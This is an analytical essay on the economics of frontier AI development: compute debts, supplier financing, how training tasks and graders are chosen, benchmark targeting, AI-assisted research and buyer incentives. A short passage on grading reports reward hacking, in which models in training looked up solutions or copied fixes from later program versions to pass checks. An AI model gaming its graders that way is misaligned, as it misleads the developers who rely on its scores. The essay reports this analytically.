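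Developers have made similar commitments. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, totalled $900.9 billion in an amended filing of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. A full year at that rate would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due, and Anthropic would also have to pay its staff. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing.

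Anthropic is in no immediate danger. Mowshowitz notes that it had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public, almost twice its obligations for those twelve months. But the obligations average more than $100 billion a year through 2030, so its cash alone will not cover them. Customers had signed up for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases by June 2026, according to Kahn, and Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that commit for several years.

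### Suppliers that pay their customers

Chip makers and cloud companies have helped to finance these orders. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a developer that spends the money on the supplier's products. NVIDIA's high margins make this attractive to NVIDIA. Suppose it invests $100 in a start-up that spends all of it on NVIDIA chips. At a gross margin of about 75%, NVIDIA gets $100 of shares for chips that cost it roughly $25. The deal is worse for NVIDIA when chips are scarce, because it could have sold the same chips to someone else for cash.

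Cen and colleagues found many such pairs, though they caution that a loop can also be a sign of a healthy industry. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, which later committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft's investment could pay for only about 5% of that order, and OpenAI must earn or raise the rest. Announcements can also exaggerate the sums. NVIDIA signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but NVIDIA's chief executive later called the figure "never a commitment", and in February 2026 the two companies were reportedly close to a deal for about $20 billion.

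Anthropic's contracts show in more detail how supplier finance creates pressure for revenue. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement that lets Anthropic pay Broadcom's chip rent with up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter instead of collecting in cash. A dollar of rent postponed for five years would grow to about $1.56. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic reaching revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets in its public filing, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they are.

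These deals may also strengthen the hardware lottery. The research group Epoch AI explains that Anthropic's short financial record makes lenders hesitate, and that Google and Broadcom reassure them because they have longer histories and more varied income. Both companies also gain when Anthropic uses more TPUs. A developer with such backers has a reason to choose methods that run well on the chips they sell.

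### What a public listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion set by SpaceX in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The first day's trading valued the company at $1.75 trillion. According to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, the company now faces pressure from shareholders to make profits, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company".

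Shareholders, however, have little power to give orders. Anthropic gave its founders a special share with 50.1% of the general vote. A separate trust generally elects most of the board, and its members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Investors who dislike a decision can sell their shares, and if that lowers the price, raising money again would be more expensive, but a founder willing to accept that can ignore them. The payments to suppliers are harder to ignore because Anthropic owes much of the money regardless of its share price.

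### The DeepSeek test

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. Investors feared that developers would soon need far fewer chips, and NVIDIA lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day.

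Spending rose instead. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to invest more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). One explanation is that when a technology becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total spending rises. Meta's plans fit this pattern. The company expects to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, yet in October it raised the lower end of its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion. But DeepSeek is only one of many influences on spending, which might have grown even faster without it.

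The DeepSeek episode weakens the claim that the richest companies alone decide what gets built. DeepSeek used chips that NVIDIA had modified to comply with American export controls, and adapted its training software to the slower connections between them. But it still used a Transformer, so it found a cheaper way to build the same type of model rather than a different type. It also had a few thousand advanced chips, more than most newcomers can afford.

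Cheaper models can increase the pressure on companies that have already ordered their computers. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the technology executive Matt Rogers calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". If Anthropic had to cut its prices to keep those customers, it would need to sell more to cover its fixed costs.

### Which capabilities this favours

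High interest rates favour products that earn money early. Suppose a developer can use a group of servers either for a coding product that would bring in 15 a year for six years, or for research on a new drug that would bring in nothing for eight years and then 120. If the developer can borrow at 4%, the coding income is worth about 79 today and the drug income about 88, so the drug is the better investment. At 9%, the rate on Broadcom's notes, the coding income is worth 67 and the drug income 60, so the developer would choose coding instead.

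Real developers have more freedom than this. One general model can serve both coding and drug research, and income from coding can pay for the drug research. A developer can also sell its models to pharmaceutical companies, and so earn money from medical research long before any drug reaches patients. Anthropic's prospectus features the drug maker Lilly as a case study. Anthropic also spends heavily on research and future models, which a company interested only in this year's revenue would not do.

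A comparison between developers would be better evidence than the example. Google can pay for AI out of its advertising business, while Anthropic depends more on outside finance and on selling its models. If the need for early revenue strongly affects which abilities developers work on, Google should put a larger share of its research than Anthropic does into abilities that will make money late or never. Google's negative cash flow would make this difference harder to detect, because Google now also has a reason to want quick returns.

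Suppliers have a clearer interest in how much computing a capability uses. A coding agent that works for hours needs more chips than a chatbot that answers one question, so it brings more revenue to NVIDIA and the data centres. But a capability must also earn enough to justify the computing it uses, as OpenAI found with Sora. Investors therefore favour capabilities that will soon earn a lot for each hour of computing. Many capabilities could meet that standard, so developers still have to choose which to train.

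## How developers choose which abilities to train

Pretraining, the first stage of training, develops many of a model's abilities together. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers have more control over which abilities improve because they pick the tasks the model practises. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

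OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the more specialised methods mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced. If he is right, the choice of training tasks mainly determines which of a model's skills become reliable. That is still a large influence, because no company will let an agent edit its accounts if the agent gets them right only one time in fifty.

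### Tasks that a computer can mark

A practice task has an instruction, a simulated workplace (the "environment") and a grader that scores the result. For a coding agent, the environment might be a copy of a real program with a fault in it, and the grader runs a set of tests to see whether the fault has gone. The model makes many attempts at the same task. A common training method then compares each attempt with the rest:

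advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose 16 of 64 attempts pass, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The program then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 64 pass or all 64 fail, there is no difference to learn from.

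A model has to succeed at a task occasionally before reinforcement learning can improve it. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI, heard that a model should pass a task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. At 0.1%, the chance is only 6%. Because reinforcement learning works best on skills the model already partly has, it adds to the path dependence that Acemoglu found in other industries.

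Grading costs also influence which abilities developers train. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task. Grading code with software tests adds little to that, but paying a lawyer $200 an hour to spend half an hour judging each of 64 attempts at a legal opinion would add $6,400. Some results also arrive too late to use in training. A teacher may not know for a year whether a new way of explaining fractions worked, and by then the developer has moved on to another model.

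Developers can replace the lawyer with a second AI model that marks each attempt against a list of criteria. This is cheap, but the model in training may learn to get high marks without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. It happens even when software tests check the work. Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that looked up the solution or found the fix in a later version of the same program. They said the most important quality of a training task is that it resists such cheating.

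Code can pass its tests without cheating and still have faults, such as being hard for the next programmer to understand. According to METR's *Notes*, a series of research updates from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Training with checkable rewards therefore favours software over fields such as teaching, and it also favours the parts of programming that a test can detect.

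### The market for practice tasks

Developers first focused on mathematics and coding, because training on problems with known answers requires little or no simulation of a workplace. More recently, training on office work has grown. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and that routine business tasks are both.

| Simulated workplace | Example of a task | What the grader checks |
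|---|---|---|
| A software project | Repair a fault | Whether the tests pass |
| A copy of Excel | Summarise revenue by region | Whether the table matches a correct one |
| A copy of a Bloomberg terminal, which supplies financial data | Find several companies' growth over five years | Whether the figures are right |
| A copy of Airbnb | Find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates | Whether the answer is right |

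Frontier developers and some newer AI companies, such as Cursor, buy environments from specialised start-ups and from data companies that used to supply mainly labelled examples. Sacra's *Competitors Bundling Environments and Labor* says that Mercor draws on a marketplace of doctors, lawyers and bankers, and reports Scale's statement that nearly half of its new training projects involve environments. Mercor is also buying Deeptune, an environment maker, according to Futurum Group's *Mercor Bets on Real-World AI Training*.

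A training environment that copies a simple website costs about $20,000, while a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Each task usually adds $200 to $2,000. Exclusive rights to a task cost four or five times as much, which may only make up for the sales the supplier could have made to other developers. Some developers build their own environments instead, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

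These sums are small compared with the cost of computing. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, while Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. But the tasks determine which abilities much of that computing trains. A hospital or legal aid charity with a good set of tasks might influence what a model learns for far less than the cost of training a model, if a developer agreed to use them.

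Companies whose products AI agents might operate also have some influence over which abilities developers train. Shopify and Stripe work with OpenAI on shopping, and Benchling works with Anthropic on biology. Barber and Denain think such companies often help build the training tasks, though the terms are private. Companies can also refuse to cooperate, as Amazon has by blocking most AI agents from its site and suing Perplexity over a shopping tool.

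### How benchmarks become targets

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, and it has the same parts as a training environment. Prime Intellect, an AI company, pays people to build environments based on well-known benchmarks. A developer can therefore train a model on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark's without seeing the benchmark's own questions. This raises the model's score but makes the score a poorer guide to how the model will do on other tasks.

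Epoch AI found possible signs of this when it examined whether AI progress had sped up. Three of its four measures accelerated around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning. The fourth, based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, did not. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training may not have focused on such conditions.

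OpenAI built its GDPval benchmark, released in September 2025, around paid work. It chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American output, favouring those with large total wages and work done mainly on computers. Experienced professionals wrote tasks from their own work, and others compared the AI's result with a human's without knowing which was which. This is more realistic than a quiz, but it measures usefulness by pay, so it leaves out unpaid work that people value, such as caring for a relative at home.

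AI has improved quickly at one ability that has no market, which suggests that developers do not improve only what customers buy. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. Epoch also gave six models 11 tasks from its own paid work, including designing graphics and writing short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet do these jobs. A win in a game is easy to check, while assessing a graphic takes judgement, so in this small comparison ease of checking predicts success better than pay does. Models may also have improved at the game because developers train general skills, such as planning, for other reasons.

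Developers also choose which scores to publish. In 2025, researchers led by Shivalika Singh found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. Testing many versions and publishing the best score can make a model look better than it is through luck alone. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error of about 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high.

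Google was more open about weaknesses when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by an automated news site, counted 19 comparisons in Google's table, of which Argon led 13, tied one and lost five. Google had run Argon's test itself in ten of the 19. An outside body had checked only one headline claim, and Argon did lead there, by 1.9 points over its closest rival. Google's table left out that rival, so readers could not tell from it how narrow the lead was.

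### The race to the next release

Record scores don't last long. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, eight successive records were broken between 31 March 2025 and 5 March 2026. They had lasted six weeks on average and two months at most. OpenAI broke its own record five times. Some of these gains were too small to mean much. For example, GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29 points, with an uncertainty of well over a point in either direction. An older model can keep selling after it loses the record, especially if it is cheaper.

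Suppose a developer can make one of two improvements to a model. The first takes a month and then adds 10 a month to earnings, while the second takes five months and then adds 30. If the model sells for six months after work begins, the quick improvement earns 50 and the slow one earns 30. If it sells for two years, the quick one earns 230 and the slow one 570. A short selling life therefore discourages slow work that benefits only one model, such as adapting it for a small group of patients. It discourages work much less when the results carry over to later models, as better training methods do.

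A rich company can survive falling behind its competitors. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that before Argon, Google went more than seven months without releasing a proprietary model above its cheaper Flash class. Argon then matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' general index. Google initially offered Argon at half price, so a typical test task cost $1.99, compared with $3.26 for Astra. At full price, it would cost $3.98. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google had released three more Gemini 4 models by 18 November. A company that depends on selling models would find a seven-month gap much harder to survive.

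### AI research as a product for the developer

The most reusable improvement is an AI system that helps build its successors, and the developer is its first user. Gertz and Kilcrease count internal use as one of four markets for AI, alongside businesses, consumers and governments. They warn that internal use may reduce transparency and create risks that governments find difficult to manage.

Anthropic's accounts show why this market is attractive. A method that cut the company's research computing by a tenth in the first half of 2026 would have been worth about $970 million, four times as much as a one-tenth cut in computing for customers. Anthropic would have gained this without selling anything, and could have spent the saving on more experiments. AI research also suits reinforcement learning, since many experiments end in a number that a program can compare with earlier results, and the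 developer already employs experts who can write the tasks.

It is harder to tell whether these tools have sped up research yet. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. A METR researcher, Thomas Kwa, argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies individual researchers get more than twice as much done. But METR (2026) cautions that the amount of code is weak evidence of research productivity, and that estimates of a twofold or fourfold gain rely on staff self-reports.

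In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested research ability more directly. Human researchers had just published a training technique that teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes, and Epoch AI asked recent models to discover one as good. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The result may not hold for other techniques, since only one was tested, but it suggests that AI was much better at carrying out research than at coming up with the central idea.

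Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a compatible conclusion in October, finding no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though some parts were becoming automated with people still involved. In November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements seem to conflict, but they may describe different months or use different standards, as AI could help greatly with some tasks while the slowest step still limits overall progress. Google also had reason to be cautious in a safety report and enthusiastic in an interview.

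The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from OpenAI's pretraining. Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. They show loss falling by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

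AI-assisted research could have caused this, but so could delayed gains from ordinary research. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The company may have solved that problem, then benefited all at once from two years of human ideas and unused computing power. Broader measures of capability show no such break. To explain the gap, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

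OpenAI took its test text from its own code, so if the company had moved its training towards software, the measure would improve faster than the model's performance in, say, history. The figures are therefore good evidence that something changed at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that AI caused the change or that every ability improved equally.

A developer can redirect its research towards this goal long before reaching it. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI agents at DeepMind already control part of the computing budget and choose experiments for the next Gemini model. The company has not disclosed how large that part is. Some leaders of the same companies want limits on such research.

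### How much goes to safety and public uses

The available figures on safety research are old and partial. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory classified about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 as safety research. Papers are a poor measure of companies' research because companies keep much of it private. The computing power used for safety research would be a better measure, but promises about it can be unreliable. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems smarter than people, over four years. It disbanded the team responsible for this work less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

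It is also difficult to say what counts as safety work. Stopping a model from cheating on its training tasks does, and developers fund it because cheating ruins the training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer says that reinforcement learning teaches models to be honest and harmless as well as to write code. The work most at risk of neglect is probably research that does not affect current products, such as research on how to control systems that do not exist yet.

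Training AI for defence can pay for itself when there are customers for it. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented the model as suited to cyber defence as well as coding and office work. Effort on public-interest science is harder to track. Faisal reports that DeepMind now uses one general algorithm for products and science, in place of separate teams for projects such as nuclear fusion and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Science may benefit from the larger budget, but outsiders can no longer use the size of those teams to judge how much effort Google puts into science.

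### Profitable to train, or only easy?

Developers may train whatever abilities are easiest to train, then sell the result. This would explain why mathematics was among the first subjects for reinforcement learning, although few customers wanted to buy proofs. Progress at a video game also fits this explanation. If it is right, changing what customers will pay for would do little to change what AI can do.

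Ease of checking explains developers' later choices less well. Mathematics tasks are relatively easy to make, but one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that demand for them might be shrinking. Meanwhile, developers were paying for elaborate copies of office software, including a $300,000 imitation of Slack. Ease alone would not explain such a shift. But one founder's remark suggests another reason for any decline in demand for mathematics tasks, which is that training on them transfers less well to other abilities. On balance, it seems likely that ease of checking limits what developers can train well, and that commerce increasingly influences what they choose within those limits.

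Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing tasks that are equally easy to grade but differ in commercial value. Preparing a company's tax return and checking whether a family qualifies for housing benefit both involve applying written rules to documents, and a program could grade either. Ease of grading would explain developers' choices well if they bought similar numbers of both tasks, but commercial value would be the better explanation if they bought many more tax-return tasks.

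Amazon's blocking of shopping agents offers another way to test whether developers choose skills more for profit or for ease of grading. Blocking makes shopping a less profitable skill but no harder to grade, because developers can train on a copy of the site. If profit matters more, orders for shopping tasks should have fallen relative to orders for similar office tasks after Amazon acted. The companies that sell training environments could settle this with their order records, which are broken down by customer, subject and date.

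## What business, government and consumer buyers reward

Buyers of AI pay for safety as well as ability, but some want much more safety than others. Gertz and Kilcrease, whose May 2026 paper centers on this difference, expect businesses and governments to be cautious because a failure could lead to legal action or deaths. They expect less caution from consumers, who rarely bear the wider risks of the products they use. If they are right, the amount developers spend on reliability will depend partly on which market grows fastest.

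Gertz and Kilcrease combined desk research with dozens of confidential interviews with chip makers, developers, investors, business users and officials in the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington and the United Arab Emirates. Interviews are a good way to learn how people in the industry think, but readers can't check them, and the paper doesn't measure how much extra anyone pays for a safer product. Gertz and Kilcrease don't claim that one kind of market causes better outcomes than another. Because they judge everything by American national security, they say little about harms such as loneliness. The table adapts their comparison and adds some of these harms.

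| Buyer | How the developer earns money | What the buyer usually wants | Harm the buyer may ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Usage fees and subscriptions | Lower costs, dependable work, compliance with the law | Lost jobs, misled customers, security breaches that spread to other firms |
| Government | Contracts | Dependable work and control over the system | Surveillance and wrongful use of force |
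| Consumer | Subscriptions, advertising, shopping commissions, selling data | Help, entertainment, company | Security risks to strangers |
| The developer itself | Faster research or profits in another business | Speed and secrecy | Dangers that outsiders cannot see |

People in the industry generally expect businesses to become the largest market for AI. But OpenAI has told investors it expects only about 40% of its revenue to come from businesses in 2030, so consumers would still matter a great deal to one of the leading developers.

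### Cheaper work that a firm can rely on

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a firm's choice between an employee and an AI agent as a comparison of "risk-adjusted" costs. The firm saves money by giving the task to whichever has the lower total. An employee's cost includes pay, mistakes, absence and the expense of finding a replacement. An AI agent's cost includes running it, a share of its development, and the expected cost of unreliable work, broken rules and damage to the firm's reputation.

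Suppose a clerk processes an insurance claim for $6 and gets one claim in 100 wrong, while an AI agent charges $0.50 and gets four in 100 wrong. If a mistake costs the insurer $100, the clerk's full cost per claim is $7 and the agent's is $4.50, so the insurer would choose the agent. If a mistake costs $300, the clerk's full cost is $9 and the agent's is $12.50, so the insurer would keep the clerk. The agent's developer could still win the business in the second case by reducing the agent's error rate below about 2.8%.

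In this example, the insurer's caution gives the developer a reason to make the agent more accurate, and the more accurate agent then replaces the clerk. Demand for reliability and demand for labour savings therefore often work together. A business market may produce AI that is safer in Gertz and Kilcrease's sense and also more AI that replaces people.

### The Turing Trap and its critics

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks companies have too much reason to replace people. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he distinguishes automation, where a machine does a person's work, from augmentation, where it helps a person do more. Both can increase output. But workers who are still needed can demand a share of the gains, while those a machine can replace lose that bargaining power and, with it, some of their political influence. The trap is that each firm may profit from automating, while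 the people who lose out become less and less able to change that direction.

Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates more value than automation in the long run. He asks readers to imagine that an inventor in ancient Greece had automated all the work people did at the time. The Greeks would have had much more leisure, but none of the inventions that account for most of the rise in living standards since then.

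Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that automating one person's work can augment another's. London taxi drivers spend years memorising the city's streets. Navigation software automated this skill, which let many people who lacked it drive for a living. A developer that sets out to copy a rare human ability may therefore help more workers than it harms.

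This is a good objection to telling developers to build one kind of AI and avoid the other, since the same software can do both, but it is a weaker answer to the argument about bargaining power. Navigation software lets almost anyone with a licence earn money as a driver, including newcomers, so each driver becomes easier to replace.

### What the usage data show

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed data on how people use AI at work. Its researchers count a conversation as automated if the user gives the model a task, such as "translate this document", and then adds little or nothing, or only passes back corrections. They count it as augmentation if the user is learning about a subject, checking their own work or developing a draft with the model.

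In a September 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through its API as automated, compared with about 50% of use in its chat product. (An API lets a company's software call the model directly.) Two months later, augmentation accounted for 52% of conversations, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Anthropic's *Learning curves* report (2026) found that by February augmentation had risen slightly in chat and automation had fallen sharply in the API.

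The fall is surprising because coding was moving from chat to the API, where people usually supervise the model less. A change in the software may explain part of it. Claude Code breaks one job into many small requests, and the researchers label each separately, so the percentages could change even if programmers were delegating as much as before. These figures give little support to the idea that businesses are moving steadily towards automation, but they don't rule it out.

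Product design seems to make a large difference to how much people delegate to a model. In a report on data from spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) rated how much the model decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than the chat and office products, and about two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. For example, someone writing a blog post in the chat and office products typically exchanged 13 rounds of messages, while the typical Claude Code user gave a single instruction. A gap remained when the products ran on the same model. A developer can therefore move people towards automation or augmentation without training a new capability.

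None of this shows what happened to anyone's job. An employee who uses AI to translate a document may lose her job, or she may spend the time saved on more useful work. Evidence on hiring is a better guide to the effect on jobs.

*Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews that Anthropic's economists held with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reduction came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. One cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another decided it didn't need junior analysts because its executives could use AI to query the company's databases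 themselves. Neely points out that junior analysts learn to question results by writing and defending such queries.

Anthropic's own workforce shows a similar pattern. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that junior staff made up a smaller share of technical hires. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), that share has fallen from nearly 30% to 9% since March 2025. The article also says researchers questioned Anthropic's motives for the report, since the company was about to sell shares and benefits if people believe its agents can do a great deal of work.

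AI's effect on jobs is harder to find across the wider economy. TechInformed describes a paper by two Anthropic economists that found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, and only tentative evidence of slower hiring among people aged 22 to 25. Switzer notes that the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs or returned to study. The same article reports that the Australian software company WiseTech announced in February 2026 that it would cut about 2,000 jobs over two years, which it called a "deep AI transformation". Such announcements are also weak evidence, because a company that wants to cut costs anyway may prefer to attribute the cuts to AI.

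Businesses seem to be using AI to avoid hiring people more often than to dismiss them. This could still cause the loss of bargaining power that worries Brynjolfsson, but the first people affected would be those who were never hired and so have no employer to bargain with.

Workers themselves have mixed hopes for AI. Anthropic's spring survey linked the answers of about 9,700 users to their use of Claude. When asked what they hoped for in ten years, over half described working with AI in a job that still felt meaningful, and just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their work. Users who delegated the most to AI were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Their optimism may be justified, or they may delegate so much because they already liked AI. The survey also reached few people in manual jobs, and only 12% of the sample were women, so its results are weak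 evidence about workers in general.

### When a firm is better off refusing the better model

A cautious business may turn down a more capable system even if it costs nothing extra to buy. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that decides how widely to use an AI system and how much to spend on protecting it. A more capable system does more useful work. But Choi assumes that the firm also gives it more access to records and more authority to act alone, so an attacker who takes control of it can do more damage. The firm's profit is

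profit = (θ + μ) × α − α² ÷ 2 − [α ÷ (α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here θ is the system's capability, α is how widely the firm uses it, and μ is how well the firm has organised itself to benefit from it. The α² term represents the growing difficulty of fitting AI into more of the business. The part in square brackets is the chance of a breach, which falls as the firm spends more on security, d. The damage from a breach is λαθ, and λ is high in industries where breaches are expensive.

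The firm should keep adding to its security budget until another dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected damage. If λθ is greater than 1, this happens at d = α × (√(λθ) − 1). Putting that back into the formula and finding the most profitable level of use gives

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

The resulting profit is α² ÷ 2. When θ is smaller than λ, an increase in capability adds less to the value of the work than to the cost of breaches and security, so the firm uses the better system less and earns less from it.

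Choi illustrates this with four industries, each of which can move from a system with capability 0.5 to one with capability 2. The values of λ reflect IBM's estimates of what a data breach costs in each industry, and μ is always 2.

| Industry | λ | Profit with the old system | Profit with the better system | Upgrade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 2.30 | 3.42 | Yes |
| Industrial | 1.14 | 1.86 | 1.96 | Yes |
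| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.76 | 1.69 | No |
| Health care | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.50 | No |

Only the relative cost of breaches comes from data, so the table does not predict which hospitals will buy which model. The result also depends on the assumption that greater capability comes with greater access. A hospital can remove the problem by giving the system access to only the records it needs for each task. Developers who want to sell to hospitals therefore have a reason to build good access controls, which may be the most useful effect of buyers' caution.

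But their refusal may not last. If capability rises to 5 in the same formula, the hospital's profit is about 1.40, more than it earned with the old system, so it would accept the powerful model even though the model is no safer. Choi adds that competition could push a firm to upgrade sooner, even if the firm, considered on its own, would have been better off refusing.

Real firms also seem less careful than the one in the model. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave their AI agents more access than necessary. But Gertz and Kilcrease cite a Census Bureau finding that only 18% of American businesses were using AI for any purpose, and they report that legal and security departments often block it. Both can be true if many firms avoid AI and the rest adopt it carelessly.

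Even a careful firm mainly protects itself. Choi considers a bank whose breach would do as much damage to outsiders as to the bank, and a regulator who can limit the bank's use of AI but not set its security budget. With the better system, the bank prefers a level of AI use of 1.84, about seven times the 0.26 that would be best for everyone, even though it already uses less AI than it would without the threat of hackers.

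### Buyers who cannot tell good AI from bad

All this assumes that a buyer knows how safe a system is. Developers publish "model cards" describing each new model, but Gertz and Kilcrease find that the cards differ from company to company and mainly suit technical readers. A manager choosing an AI customer-service agent would struggle to learn from a model card how often the agent will invent a refund policy.

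The economist George Akerlof analysed this problem in 1970 using second-hand cars, some of which are "lemons" with hidden faults. Suppose four in ten AI systems are good and worth $27 to a buyer, and the rest are lemons worth $4.50. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $13.50. If a good system costs $15 to make, its seller loses money and leaves the market, which lowers the average and drives out more good sellers. Careful safety work adds to a developer's costs in the same way, and the developer can't recover them through a higher price when customers can't see the result.

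Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people choose in such a market. They asked 330 people recruited online to make 30 decisions each about whether a photograph of skin showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Earlier research suggested that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents.

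The researchers varied the number of lemons among the ten systems and how much participants could see. Some saw only the systems' names. Others saw a label rating each system's test accuracy as high or low, but a third of the lemons were rated high, as a system might be if it did well on a benchmark and badly on unfamiliar cases. A final group saw a second score that exposed every lemon. Each round used new systems, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

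The middle columns of the table follow from this design. The last column gives the estimated benefit of the accuracy labels in the experiment.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system picked at random is right | Chance if the buyer picks one with a high label | Extra coins earned per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 36 |
| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% | 24 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 8 (could be chance) |

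Participants who saw no labels chose lemons about as often as someone picking at random would. They were also slow to learn how common lemons were. Participants with no labels or only accuracy labels handed over about 60% of decisions to AI when three systems were lemons. When nine were lemons, they still handed over about a third, although they would have done much better alone. Accuracy labels helped people pick better systems but did not noticeably change how often they used AI.

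Full information worked best, raising earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions in the market with nine lemons. But participants used AI for only 58% of decisions, even though they could identify a system that was right nine times in ten. The researchers suggest overconfidence, distrust or a wish to stay in control as explanations. A developer that proves its system is excellent may therefore win fewer customers than the system's quality warrants.

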